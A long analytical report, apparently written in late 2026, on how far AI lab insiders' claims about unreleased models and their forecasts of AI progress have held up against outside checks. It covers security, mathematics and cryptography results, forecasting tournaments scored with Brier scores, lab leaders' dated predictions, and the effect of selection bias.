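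It is less certain that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than earlier AI tools. Mozilla, however, considered it as good as elite security researchers.

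Carlini and colleagues also wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask for an exploit in the evening and have a working one by morning. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside users thought such models might still need considerable human expertise. Both accounts can be true, because the engineers only needed a working exploit, while a company's security team also has to decide which of hundreds of reports are real and fix the ones that matter.

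### Proofs from unreleased models

Mathematical results are much easier to check. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Unlike GPT-5 the previous October, the model had produced a new argument, and the mathematicians could judge it without knowing anything about the model.

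OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 came with a computer-checked proof. The checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they care about, but that is far less work than reading the whole argument. Here, the formal statement is that the equations of fluid flow break down under a smooth outside force, so the proof doesn't cover a fluid with no force acting on it.

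A correct proof can still leave doubts about how the model found it. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. It also reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of adopting the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Whether the accusation is true matters for judging what the model could do without such a lead.

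Outsiders can also check claims about an unreleased model's cryptography results when the company publishes the attack. In July 2026, Anthropic published two results from Claude Mythos. One was an attack on a digital signature scheme called HAWK. The other improved on known attacks against a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher, that uses fewer rounds of scrambling. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, discussed both the next day in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* and described the model as still unreleased.

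### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

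Anthropic had coincidentally published a different cryptographic result that Monday, which allows a direct comparison with the withheld discovery. The published work described a theoretical attack, using a quantum computer, on some of the new "post-quantum" methods that should eventually replace today's encryption. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* reports that vague posts from employees and claims from researchers who said they had seen the findings preceded the paper. Publication gave others a specific result to assess. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the new methods as weaker than expected but still fit for use. The withheld discovery set off online speculation that attackers would soon be able to break into banks and much of the internet.

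People outside the companies examined the withheld discovery, or at least heard the details. On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". This is better evidence than a company's own announcement, because the agency has no AI model to sell. But the NCSC did not discover the same facts fully independently, because it had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

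The US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but three agencies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two assessments. The weaknesses might help a well-funded intelligence service but not an ordinary criminal, which could explain the difference. Whitehouse said much the same, and expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security".

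Both companies also acted on their claims by bringing forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027. An action like this is evidence of sincerity if someone who didn't believe the claim would be less likely to take it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with a real discovery would hurry its switch 80% of the time, and a company that was exaggerating would do so 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a listener who had thought a real discovery was 50% likely should raise that to 80%.

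The real ratio may be lower. Both companies would have had to switch eventually, so the only extra burden is switching sooner, and they have promised to do so but have not finished. They also have an interest in appearing responsible, since they used the same statement to argue against slowing legitimate cryptographic research. The NCSC, which knew about the discovery, kept its deadline for the most important systems at the end of 2030, which is consistent with a serious weakness that nobody expects to cause harm soon.

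Despite their criticism, Schneier and Lie accepted Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview as evidence of seriousness, since a company normally wants to sell its best product. But announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also attracts attention, and a company short of computing power may have little capacity to sell it anyway. Even if Anthropic sincerely believed the model was dangerous, it could have overestimated how much better the model was at finding flaws.

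The companies' December statement did not include hashes of their findings. Publishing hashes, as Anthropic did in April, would have let outsiders confirm later what the companies had known and when.

### What separates the claims that held up

| Claim | Who could check it | How long that took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 solved over 25% of FrontierMath (December 2024) | Epoch AI | Almost four months | The released model scored about 10%, but the model and the test had both changed |
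| An OpenAI model reached gold level at the olympiad (July 2025) | Any mathematician, from the published proofs | Possible as soon as the proofs were online | Held up, with a dispute over marking |
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems (October 2025) | Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list | Almost no time | False: it had found existing solutions |
| Mythos Preview was a leap in writing exploits (April 2026) | AISI, Epoch AI and Glasswing partners | About two months | Held up |
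| Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws (April 2026) | Glasswing partners and software developers | Months, still incomplete | Many real flaws, but the size of the advance is unclear |
| An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture (May 2026) | Nine outside mathematicians | Within the month | Held up |
| OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem (September 2026) | Anyone able to run a proof checker and read the statement | The proof came already checked | Held up, with a dispute over credit |
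| Unreleased models found weaknesses in cryptography now in use (December 2026) | US and British officials | Before the joint statement | Officials confirmed a valid discovery, but the public can't judge its size |

Most of the claims that held up came with a product, such as a proof, that others could inspect without using the model. Such a product can make it almost unnecessary to trust the company. If a proof checker accepted every correct claim and only one in a thousand mistaken ones, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 1,000. It would raise a listener's confidence in the claim from 20% to 99.6%. An employee's word alone rarely justifies such a large increase.

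A benchmark score measures how often a model succeeds, so it doesn't come with a product that others can check on its own. Checking it requires the same model, problems and settings. o3's critics had none of these. The early argument over Mythos Preview went wrong for a similar reason, because people were discussing two versions under one name. The exploit claim held up only after AISI ran its own tests on the model.

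Weil's Erdős claim also came with evidence that others could inspect, the papers GPT-5 had found, but it was still false. Such evidence lets others correct a false claim within days, but it supports only a narrow claim. The papers showed that GPT-5 could search the literature, and the olympiad proofs showed that a model could solve five hard problems once. Neither shows how often the model would succeed on new problems, or how much help it had.

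### What famous cases cannot show

The table can't be used to estimate how often lab staff are right about unreleased models. Four of the six claims with a clear outcome held up if o3 counts as a failure, which is debatable. Even if the six were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%. The sample is far from random, since these claims became famous for being spectacular or embarrassing.

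The proofs are the most misleading part of the record. A company announces a solved problem only once it has a proof, and it has no reason to announce the hundreds of problems on which its model made no progress. Published proofs will therefore nearly always be correct when checked, even if the model rarely succeeds. To estimate its success rate, outsiders would need the full list of problems the company tried, ideally one it had to publish before the attempts began.

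All eight claims also come from two companies and concern mathematics or computer security, where a result is often either right or wrong and an expert can quickly check it. None is an unquantified claim that the next model is much better, which policymakers often hear from lab staff in private. None concerns medicine, law or teaching, where even a released model can take years to judge.

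## Have insiders forecast AI progress better than outsiders?

The public record doesn't show that insiders have forecast AI progress better than outsiders. Forecasters outside the labs have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability, while lab leaders have often predicted advances too early. There are exceptions on both sides. For example, OpenAI's forecast for discoveries in 2026 was far too modest, and many outsiders expected programming scores to rise faster than they did.

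### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures how far a stated probability was from what happened. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

In 2022, a group of superforecasters, who have excellent records on past questions but are usually not AI specialists, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A group of domain experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. Scored by squared error, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, the superforecasters get (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts get (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

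Forecasters can't expect to improve their score by exaggerating their confidence. If someone believes an event is 70% likely and says so, they will score 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.21 by their own estimate. If they claim to be certain, they will score either 0 or 1, and their expected score worsens to 0.30. An executive's statement to an interviewer that something is "quite likely" can't be scored this way because it doesn't give a numerical probability.

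One bad score doesn't mean someone is a bad forecaster, because an event with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve. A fair comparison requires insiders and outsiders to answer many of the same questions.

### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and about half were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other participants' forecasts more accurate. Participants last changed their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

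By 2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
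| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

When these forecasts are scored as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters average 0.82 and the experts 0.58, where lower is better, so the experts were clearly less wrong about AI. But the experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in green technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts' better result on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology that happened to be more accurate for AI.

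Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

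The tournament is good evidence about specialists and generalists but weaker evidence about insiders, because an expert on AI risk at a university or think tank has no access to unreleased models.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress in 2025. Most of the 421 respondents came through its posts on X and its newsletter, so they were unusually interested in AI. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, found that 73% had some professional or academic experience in the field, though most of these people had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

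| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
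| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good overall, and the one for FrontierMath was almost exact. Respondents had some help, though, because OpenAI's announcement of o3 on December 20, 2024 raised the best reported FrontierMath score to about 24%. The survey's organisers later added this figure to the form.

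Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, registered her answers on December 13. When she reviewed her forecasts for the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and underestimated it only on FrontierMath. An OpenAI employee who knew o3's FrontierMath score on December 13 could have corrected that underestimate, but the score was public a week later.

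Respondents' forecasts were least accurate for the Cybench test. Some had reasoned that labs would not want to publish high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Lab staff would have had a better idea of what their own companies planned to publish.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so these forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what a forecast of 50% on every question would have scored. Respondents were furthest off on weapons, where they underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training. OpenAI's staff had an advantage on these questions, since their company ran the tests and set the ratings.

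People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The group that expected it later was very slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. A strong belief that powerful AI is close, which is common among lab staff, is therefore not by itself evidence that someone will forecast next year's results well.

### An expert panel and the Millennium Prize

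The Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025, with 339 experts in its first year. It picked people whom policymakers and business leaders would be most inclined to consult, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, 277 of the experts answered questions about AI in science for LEAP's *Wave 2*. They included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers.

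*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution about a year after the survey closed, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026.

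A 60% forecast for something that happened has a decent Brier score of 0.16, but that score ignores the timing. If the experts thought a solution was equally likely in each year up to 2040, their forecast works out at about 6% for the first year, which would have scored 0.88. They probably thought later years were more likely, which would make the score for the first year even worse.

Some people made the opposite mistake. In 2024, Aidan McLau put a 60% chance on one of OpenAI's o-series models solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That forecast scored 0.36, even though the event came less than a year after the deadline.

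The panel's latest published timelines are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute asked panelists when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

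The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These answers predate the Navier–Stokes proof, and the panel may give earlier dates next time.

Panelists in the same survey also forecast the longest software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that any AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. When the survey opened, the record on METR's tests was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR had tested an early version of that model in March, so people at METR and Anthropic could have known before the survey began that forecasts like these would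 probably be too low.

The institute asked the panelists twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale for technologies. Experts raised their average rating by 0.20 points and superforecasters by 0.39. Even so, Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's early forecasts fell far short of what lab leaders were saying.

### What lab leaders predicted

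Lab leaders rarely take part in forecasting tournaments, so their record has to come from speeches, interviews and company documents. The table scores some of their dated forecasts as of early December 2026.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed, though Amodei disputes this |
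| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Disputed |
| Sam Altman, June 2025 | AI will produce novel insights | 2026 | Met |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI will be capable of "very small discoveries" | 2026 | Met, and much too cautious |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | AI will be smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 | Pending, probably a miss |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" will match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Pending |
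| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | AI will replace the work of software engineers | January 2027 | Pending |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | People and AI will together make a Nobel-level discovery | May 2027 | Pending |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | Someone will probably develop AGI during this US president's term | January 2029 | Pending |
| Demis Hassabis, 2025 | AI will invent hypotheses on the level of relativity | 2028 to 2030 | Pending |

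Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a public event in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing essentially all of it. Amodei later said that the 90% forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and then, when pressed, that it was true "on many teams".

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), by the AI safety group Redwood Research, checked Amodei's forecast a little over seven months after he made it. It estimated that AI was writing about half of the lines Anthropic added to its shared code, and about 90% on a minority of teams. The company-wide share would be closer to 90% if it included every script that someone ran once and threw away. Redwood Research read "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, which gives Amodei a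 Brier score of 0.42.

The forecast may have been late rather than completely wrong. Redwood Research expected the real figure to reach 90% after 9 to 15 months. On March 13, 2026, a year after Amodei spoke, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged that AI might well be writing 90% or more of all new lines of code, but still found Amodei's remarks too facile. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that nobody badly needs. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive. Amodei said only that AI "may" write "essentially all" of the code, which is hard to prove wrong.

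Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, made the forecast that most clearly missed. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, rated this 2024 forecast mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Musk's next forecast was even more ambitious. It will come true only if AI is at least as good as every human at everything by December 31.

OpenAI made the opposite error. In 2025 it expected AI to be capable of very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and the company's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem four months later. The forecast was about two years too slow, even though whoever wrote it presumably knew more about OpenAI's research than almost anyone.

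Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in June 2025 that AI would produce novel insights in 2026. In February 2026, Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings* (2026) reported early signs of this but called the standard inherently subjective. The proofs later that year met any reasonable version of that standard. They don't settle the forecast by Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, because he excluded proving existing conjectures and asked for AI that could come up with something like the Riemann hypothesis itself.

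Anthropic's forecast is the most important of those about to come due. The company expected systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines; use every interface available to a person doing digital work; reason on their own for hours, days or even weeks; and interface with the physical world. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave Politico the same dates, as Willison noted at the time. The 88-hour Navier–Stokes run shows that AI can work on one hard problem for days. Matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines is a much harder condition, and in August 2026 Anthropic was still polling its staff on whether AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

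In May 2026, Clark predicted that people and AI working together would make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize within a year. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026), he also expected companies run by AI to bring in millions in revenue within 18 months and said AI might be able to develop its own successors by the end of 2028.

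Clark's Nobel forecast will be hard to score. The year's best-known results are in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, and prize committees often wait years to honour a discovery. On September 23, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first "discovery" in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that some people object to treating an AI system as a discoverer because, in their view, new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools. Clark's wording avoids that objection, but whether a discovery is "worthy of a Nobel Prize" is a matter of opinion until the prize is awarded for it.

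Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would work on their own for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. If that means completing tasks that take a person eight hours, whether he was right depends on how reliable the model has to be. METR estimates that Mythos Preview could complete such tasks half of the time but not 80% of the time.

Outsiders also overestimated progress. Taylor's collection includes many people who don't work at a lab, and most of the forecasts about 2025 that she could score had expected too much. One anonymous account predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of that year, but the best model scored about 37%. Taylor points out that people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make striking short-term predictions. Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, correctly predicted that no single system would complete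 more than four tasks from a list of difficult ones by the end of 2025.

### Forecasts by former OpenAI staff

People who have left a lab can speak more freely, and two of them have written unusually detailed forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year.

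The group graded its own predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, so a change that the scenario expected after ten months took about fifteen. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The individual results varied a lot:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
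- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario's leading company.
- The leading American companies were about zero to two months apart, and the scenario had the leader three to nine months ahead.

If progress continued at 65% of the predicted speed, the events the scenario sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so it moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

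The group deserves credit for making predictions specific enough to fail, but it had to make choices when grading them. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and taking the median gives 84%. The group preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 were about computing power. The length of programming tasks that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the speed predicted by the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the speed shown in the graph it had originally published, which contained an error. An outsider might reasonably have used the published graph. The group's expected dates moved later during 2025 and then slightly earlier again, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

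Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade.

Kokotajlo's most impressive forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, predates any job at a lab. It came out in 2021, a year before OpenAI hired Kokotajlo, and described the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could mistake it for a slightly garbled but reasonable history of what followed. The post is evidence that a careful outsider could foresee a great deal from public information, although it became famous because its predictions turned out well, and similar posts that turned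 out badly did not.

### The argument against deferring to insiders

In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued that journalists and policymakers should stop deferring to insiders about the future of AI. They were responding to a sudden change in what insiders were saying. For most of 2024, industry leaders had said that companies could keep improving models by making them larger. Then news reports revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and a leading believer in larger models, said that the age of scaling was over.

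According to the essay, seeing unreleased models puts insiders at most a few months ahead, because several companies are close to the frontier and some publish a great deal. That lead matters little in a three-year forecast. Insiders' technical expertise gives them little advantage either, since universities have experts too and most AI forecasts only extend a trend, which doesn't take deep expertise. Progress also depends on business and society, which engineers tend to neglect. The essay's example is self-driving cars, about which the industry was too optimistic for most of a decade.

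Insiders also have incentives to make certain claims. Sutskever had reason to praise scaling while OpenAI was raising money, and to play it down after he founded a company with much less capital. Narayanan and colleagues add that whistleblowers who had hinted at secret knowledge relied mostly on the same speculation as everyone else, though they revealed new facts about how OpenAI handled safety.

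One reply is that insiders can be biased and still be well informed. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, a commenter said that anyone who wanted to know how fast cars would be in five years could reasonably ask the car industry. Another objected that carmakers would exaggerate to win subsidies and attention. As a compromise, someone suggested asking workers and technicians off the record and giving little weight to chief executives. That would avoid some of the sales talk, but nobody else could check the testimony.

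A second reply is that a few months can matter a great deal. The essay's estimate of the insiders' lead is consistent with the three or four months that the release dates of major models suggest. That is a small advantage in a forecast about 2030, but it could be most of the warning a government gets if it has to decide whether to prepare for a wave of cyberattacks this summer.

Events since then have supported parts of the essay. It said it was too early to declare the end of scaling, and in 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster. It predicted quick gains from letting models compute for longer, especially in fields with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and programming, and the most impressive results of 2026 came from mathematics and computer security. But it questioned whether using millions of tokens on one problem would ever be useful outside benchmarks, and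 OpenAI's 10,000 agents must have used far more than that on Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI's loss record also suggests another explanation for Sutskever's turnaround. He worked at the company until mid-2024 and may have been describing its long stall after GPT-4, whether or not he also had a financial motive. But Anthropic's loss kept falling in those years, so OpenAI's stall did not reflect a limit on the whole field. This fits the essay's conclusion better than its reasoning, because insiders did know something important that outsiders didn't, but listeners who took it as a forecast for the industry would still have been wrong.

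The mathematical results of 2026 count against trusting outsiders instead. In December 2025 or soon after, Cotra listed five things that AI probably wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four of them. One was writing, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. Treated as an 80% forecast that failed, this gets a Brier score of 0.64. Cotra was right that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad, since two Chinese companies announced perfect scores in July. Her median forecast for the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 169, but Epoch AI reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174.

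### Test scores and economic effects

Both insiders and outsiders have forecast test scores better than AI's economic effects. Test scores tend to follow trends that anyone can extend. Economic effects also depend on prices, regulations, and how fast companies change the way they work.

The largest errors so far concern revenue. The AI Digest respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, about half the true figure, and Cotra predicted $17 billion. Both had expected faster technical progress than almost anyone else. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date. Epoch AI puts the real one at about $6.4 billion. But even a respondent who started from $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

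AI 2027 came closer with its forecast for OpenAI. It predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year.

Revenue measures what customers pay, but it is weaker evidence of how much they benefit, since a company may buy AI tools for all its programmers before it knows whether the tools help. Lab executives have an advantage in forecasting revenue because they see sales and contracts before anyone else. They don't have a similar view of their customers' businesses, where effects on productivity and jobs appear.

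Lab leaders' forecasts about jobs are also the ones that go furthest beyond their evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei repeated a prediction that AI would take over software engineers' work within a year and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. The first deadline is a few weeks away. People will probably disagree about whether that prediction came true, as they did with the forecast about code, because AI can do most of the programming at a company that still employs all its programmers.

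Narayanan thinks such effects will generally lag behind what models can do. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he argues that a system that books travel or drives a car has to act in real situations, fail, and learn from its failures. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. This is a reason to expect slow change in jobs where mistakes have serious consequences, but it applies much less to mathematics, where a failed proof harms nobody.

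Outsiders have overestimated social effects too. AI Digest respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Some had expected alarm over lost jobs, but that alarm didn't come in 2025.

### Why nobody can name a winner

No study has asked lab staff and outsiders the same questions, with the same deadlines, and scored both groups. The existing records mix hard questions with easy ones. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that always predicted no change did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who predicted no change on only such questions would have an excellent Brier score without knowing anything about AI.

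Insiders also seldom give probabilities, and without probabilities even a carefully kept record is hard to interpret. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual outside review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% success rate would be poor for forecasts made with near certainty but impressive for long shots.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI had advanced about as expected over the previous three years, give or take "a year or two", though the specific direction it took in programming had surprised him. A two-year margin is so wide for a three-year forecast that very different outcomes would also have counted as roughly right.

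The forecasts that reach the public are not typical either. Suppose 200 people at a lab privately estimate when AI will be able to do their jobs, and 20 of them say within two years. If reporters quote only those 20, readers will think the whole lab agrees. If AI then takes six years to reach that point, every insider will appear to have been wrong, even if most of the 200 had said six years.

Some of the best-informed people can't publish forecasts. *What 2026 Looks Like* promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but OpenAI limited what Kokotajlo could say in public as an employee. The sequel came out only after Kokotajlo had left the company and lost access to its unreleased models.

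## How do selection and self-interest shape what insiders believe and say?

The public hears an insider's opinion only if that person joined a lab, stayed long enough to learn something and chose to speak. Colleagues at the lab also influence what that person thinks. Each of these four factors can move the average opinion away from the truth even if everyone is honest, and money can strengthen all of them.

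### Who joins a lab

Someone who expects AI to be a modest technology has little reason to join a company that is trying to build superhuman systems. Worry, as well as enthusiasm, draws people who expect rapid progress to such companies. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Many belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. People who worried about AI in 2021 mostly did so because they expected it to become very powerful, so they had unusual forecasts before they saw any of the company's internal results.

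Anthropic also selected applicants partly for their attitudes. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post investigation that found the company screened recruits with a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs. A hiring manager told one unsuccessful candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". If the culture includes a belief that powerful AI is coming, an interview like this will tend to select people who share it.

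In a few cases, outsiders can see what an employee believed before joining. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he led a team that investigated how soon powerful AI might arrive and how badly it might turn out. He announced his move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). His team had published research on these questions for years, so his belief that AI will matter enormously can't have come from Anthropic's salary or office culture.

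### How much error selection can cause

Suppose many people guess what score the best AI model will reach on some test in two years, and the true answer will be 60. Their guesses are normally distributed around 60 with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them guess between 50 and 70. If only the people who guess above 70, about 16% of the total, go to work at labs, the average guess among lab employees will be about 75. That is 15 points too high, even if everyone reports their guess honestly.

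The exact figure comes from a standard formula for the average of everyone above a cut-off:

Average error = φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c))

Here c is the cut-off in standard deviations, φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at that point, and 1 − Φ(c) is the share of people above the cut-off. For a cut-off of 1, the result is 0.242 / 0.159, or about 1.53.

The guesses of the people who joined would also vary less, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points instead of 10. An outsider who polled a thousand of them would find their guesses clustered closely around 75 and might take that agreement as strong evidence, but polling more of them wouldn't remove an error that the whole group shares.

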